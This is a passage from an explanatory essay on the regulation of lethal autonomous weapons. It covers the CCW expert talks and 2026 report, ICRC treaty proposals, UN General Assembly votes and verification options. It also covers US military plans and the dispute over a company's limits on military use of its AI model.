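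Criminal charges would also face the same obstacles as in the bus case. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) consider whether the doctrine of command responsibility could apply to such software. One requirement they examine, again, is a relationship between a superior and a subordinate.

In the Corfu Channel case, the court also held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. So a government could be responsible if it learns that an agent is attacking hospitals from a local data centre and does nothing, even if nobody knows who sent the agent. This rule does not help if the agent has spread to 20 countries whose governments have not noticed it. A patient harmed by such an agent may have to seek compensation from her own government because she cannot identify anyone else to sue.

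## What states have agreed and what they refuse

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so courts and commanders must apply rules that states wrote with human attackers in mind. States have discussed new rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of these weapons and on the need for human judgement and control, but in November they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

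### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or limits particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The CCW has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This keeps the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the talks, because nobody can outvote them, but it also lets each of them remove any text it opposes.

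In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, of which there is an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

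The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the experts finished, shows how consensus shapes a text. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, thought "should" might make existing duties look optional, so he deleted the whole paragraph. Austria regretted this because the paragraph had covered, among other things, the manufacture of these weapons.

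### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and many states want a two-tier treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can adequately control or that target people, and regulate the others, for instance by limiting what they may target and how long they may operate.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for both tiers. It would prohibit any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A border gun that fires at person-sized objects would be illegal however accurate it was, and so would a swarm programmed to target men of fighting age. A munition that attacks tanks would remain legal even with people inside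 them.

The ICRC would also restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, but stops being one when they get off and the army has no further use for it. A munition that had correctly recognised the bus as a target could still strike it after that point. The restriction would prevent that mistake, but it would not protect a civilian bus that a sensor mistakes for a tank.

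The ban on targeting people has a military drawback, because an army could not use such weapons even against infantry on a front line that civilians had left long ago. The ICRC argues that the weapons would spread beyond the front line, since police might adopt them, and armed groups and criminals might capture or modify them. Recognising surrender would also remain difficult, even where there are no civilians.

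### The definition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Delegations argued about this paragraph until the last day. A few hours before they adopted the report, In den Bosch stated for the record how they should read the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript.

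On his reading, a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The Kargu-2 drone, which can fly manually or autonomously, would therefore be an autonomous weapon even if an army usually flew it by hand. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Manufacturers could have kept a weapon outside such definitions by describing its autonomous mode as a secondary feature.

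In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which covers targets that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they give the weapon only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to attack. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

Ireland and Colombia treat the chair's reading as part of what states agreed. Türkiye was more guarded, saying the definition was descriptive and left future understandings open.

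The definition probably does not cover software with no weapon attached. The December draft required at least one weapon in the combination, and the system has to be able to engage a target. Decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven would therefore fall outside it. If an army linked such software to armed drones and stopped requiring an officer's approval, the combination would meet the definition.

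It is less clear whether a convention on conventional weapons covers autonomous cyber agents. An agent can select and attack a target by itself, but a government could deny that code is a conventional weapon or that erasing a hospital's records is "lethal", so states will have to include cyber agents explicitly if they want to cover them.

### The wording on judgement and control

The experts agreed that control and human judgement are needed to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. At the September preparatory meeting, the United States said that the paragraphs on control reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". The United Nations transcript also records the ICRC praising the statement that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

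Governments have already interpreted the references to control differently. Italy said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye said that the references created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

A commander could therefore set a target profile and a search area, launch a munition that nobody can recall, and claim to have met the standard, even if the area is farmland full of civilian lorries. The ICRC complained that the report mostly restates general principles without turning them into the operational guidance that users and developers need.

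Earlier drafts went further. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The organisation and several governments listed provisions that did not survive:

- The July draft would have prohibited using these weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.
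- It would also have required them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- Ireland wanted lawyers to review a weapon again after someone had modified it.
- Norway wanted a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets.
- The July draft's references to design and development would have extended the rules to decisions that engineers make years before an attack.

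Some of the objections to these provisions were about language. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not consider the terms on predictability and reliability to be agreed in the law of war. But the experts could have defined these terms, as they defined the weapons. Without a test of predictability, an army has no agreed way to show that its munition can distinguish buses from tanks.

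He also made a smaller change that matters for control, relaxing a requirement to ensure that people understood the weapon's use and effects. He thought this difficult to guarantee, so the text now requires only that the use and effects *can* be understood. An army could meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if the commander never read it, but tracing responsibility depends on what the commander actually understood.

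The deletions do not make unpredictable weapons lawful, because the report is not binding and the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies. Panama stressed that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with such obligations. Human Rights Watch also objects that the final version covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to all international law. The report therefore contains almost nothing about police use of drones over crowds in peacetime.

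### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states cannot block its resolutions, but the resolutions do not bind anyone. Its First Committee, on disarmament, votes on a draft before the full Assembly does. Most states have supported every resolution on autonomous weapons:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
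| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

India and Russia were among the five states that voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations. A year later, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to another United Nations summary. In November 2025, 156 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and 164 did so when the full Assembly voted in December.

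These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because a government could vote for the December 2025 resolution and still oppose a ban. That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that the law of war and human rights law both apply to autonomous weapons. It calls on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty without endorsing them, and adds that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

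The First Committee approved another resolution in October 2026. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The number in favour has hardly changed since 2023, and the disagreement is now with a small group that includes the states most able to build these weapons.

A 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command systems suggests that some states object to UN rules more than to human control. The General Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of such AI. The United Nations reports that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Yet France, the United Kingdom and the United States had declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

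### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

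The parties agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity.

Campaigners were harsher. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The story also quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

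The new mandate is stronger than the old one in one respect, because the experts must now work on an instrument, not just elements for one. Several governments had said in September that merely extending the old mandate would be unacceptable. But the consensus rule still applies, so a state that refused binding rules in 2026 can refuse them again in 2028. The two years will matter only if some government changes its position or the experts write rules precise enough to be useful without being binding.

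### The case for binding rules

The ICRC and its allies accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but argue that its general duties leave too much to each army's interpretation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand wants common obligations that would strengthen compliance. For example, Russia and France could both accept that an attack must spare civilians and still set very different limits on a munition's flight time, whereas a treaty could set the same limit for both.

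Specific bans can also be easier to apply than general principles. Under existing law, a prosecutor must examine the place, the sensor, the alternatives and what the commander knew to show that an anti-personnel swarm was unlawful. Under the ICRC's proposal, the prosecutor would only need to show that the swarm had a target profile for people. States similarly adopted a specific ban on blinding lasers, although the law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

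The remaining argument is that a weapon is easier to ban before armies have bought large numbers of it, trained people to use it and built their plans around it. Supporters also say they have enough agreement to begin negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. These included 66 of the parties to the CCW, just over half.

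### The case for existing law

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It also says that human control is important and that these weapons could reduce harm. The claim about reducing harm resembles the older American argument that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate.

Militaries have a real need for autonomous weapons, especially where jamming cuts off remote pilots or missiles arrive too fast for human approval. A government that accepted a strict rule while its enemy ignored it might lose soldiers or territory. Türkiye therefore opposes using the experts' work as the basis for a binding instrument, and insists that their report should not restrict legitimate research and industry.

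At the September meeting, the United States focused on unfinished legal and technical work. It wanted more detail on how existing rules apply and on when states should review modified weapons, and suggested a multi-year mandate with specialist subgroups. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their obligations. Israel said only that the CCW was the right forum and that the report left open what kind of instrument would follow.

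Singapore accepted that many see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but doubted that one would be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out.

These arguments work better against a hasty or badly drafted treaty than against having a treaty at all. A narrow ban on weapons that target people would not affect missile defence. The claim that existing law is enough would also be more persuasive if the same governments had accepted a clear account of what that law requires. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States helped remove references to predictability and reliability that would have formed part of such an account.

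### China, India and Ukraine

China and India took less definite positions. China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the convention, and wanted the parties to agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate". In the United Nations transcript, China neither calls for a binding treaty nor rejects one, so it can still join whichever side prevails.

India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation", but wanted the group to keep deliberating rather than start negotiating. It warned against stigmatising new technologies, said that states face different security conditions, and opposed parallel talks elsewhere. It also suggested that governments share their experience of applying the elements at home. This position is softer than its vote against the 2023 resolution, but still some way from the seven countries' proposal.

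Ukraine did not speak in that discussion. It has an obvious reason to want autonomy because it uses drones under jamming, but this does not establish its diplomatic position.

### Whether willing states could go ahead alone

The 100 or so supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. States did this in the 1990s, when the CCW only limited anti-personnel mines, and they agreed a ban in 1997. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that moving the subject to another forum would deepen divisions. Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

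The history of the mine ban supports both sides. More than 160 states joined, and many destroyed their stocks. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could still restrain its members, their arms exports and perhaps their suppliers. It would be least likely to restrain governments that feared invasion.

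### How anyone could check

Verification is a serious obstacle. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone's autonomy may depend on software that an army can change after an inspection. The chair's capability test makes this worse in one way, because loading target-recognition software could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon overnight without changing its appearance. Inspectors might ask to read the code, but Türkiye has already said that nobody should take the experts' report to require states to share source code or training data.

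States could partly solve the verification problem by writing rules about physical features, which inspectors could check without seeing any code. For example, a battery limits how long a munition can loiter, and a drone without a receiver cannot accept a recall order. Inspectors could also test a disarmed drone by showing it people, vehicles and decoys and recording what it tried to attack.

If an army has 1,000 drones and 100 of them carry forbidden software, inspectors who test 30 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. If only ten carry the software, the chance falls to about 26%. Random inspection would probably miss small-scale cheating but catch cheating on the scale that a large swarm requires.

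An army could still change a drone's software after an inspection. To help detect this, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved software, as it could for its attack logs. Inspectors could then compare the fingerprint with the software on drones they chose at short notice, and after an attack, investigators could check any memory that survived in the wreckage in the same way. A match would prove only that the drone carried the declared software, so inspectors would also have to test that software. These checks would not find drones that an army kept hidden.

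The law of war has never depended mainly on inspectors. The ban on blinding lasers has none, and states appear largely to have kept to it. Armies comply partly because they train soldiers in the rules, lawyers review weapons, and companies hesitate to sell what their governments have outlawed. Limits on autonomous weapons may not hold as well, because autonomy is valuable to armies and blinding lasers were of limited military use. But a state that wants to keep control of its own weapons has reason to test them and record what they do. A ban on cyber agents would be harder to check, because there may be no physical weapon to inspect.

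### American policy and the new command

Until states agree on binding rules, the main limits on these weapons are national. In the United States they come from Directive 3000.09, a department policy that the government can rewrite without asking Congress or any other country. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to field uncrewed weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for having the command working at a basic level. The command would then be operating months before the experts in Geneva are due to finish.

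Creating a command of this kind requires legislation. The memorandum adds that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It describes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry. Uncrewed craft need not be autonomous, but a plan for large numbers of them creates pressure to automate, because each remotely piloted craft needs a pilot.

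A single command could also improve control. The memorandum orders the armed services to create career fields for robotics. Specialists who spend years with autonomous weapons might know better than the Patriot crews of 2003 did when to distrust them. Whether they can act on that knowledge will depend on the rewritten directive and on how many weapons each specialist must supervise.

### Limits set by suppliers

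Armies buy much of their AI from companies, which can refuse to sell it or attach conditions. One company's refusal has little effect if another can supply something as good, as when Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven.

In 2026 Anthropic was willing to supply Claude to the Pentagon, but not for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and the dispute went to court. That could include autonomous weapons, since neither American policy nor international law bans them as such.

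Each side had a reasonable concern. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and may have good reason to think the model too unreliable to choose whom to kill. But few people would want a private company to decide during a war which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. The company may also be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network, so its limit would depend on the customer's honesty. And a contract binds only its signatories, so a rival supplier or a foreign army can ignore it.
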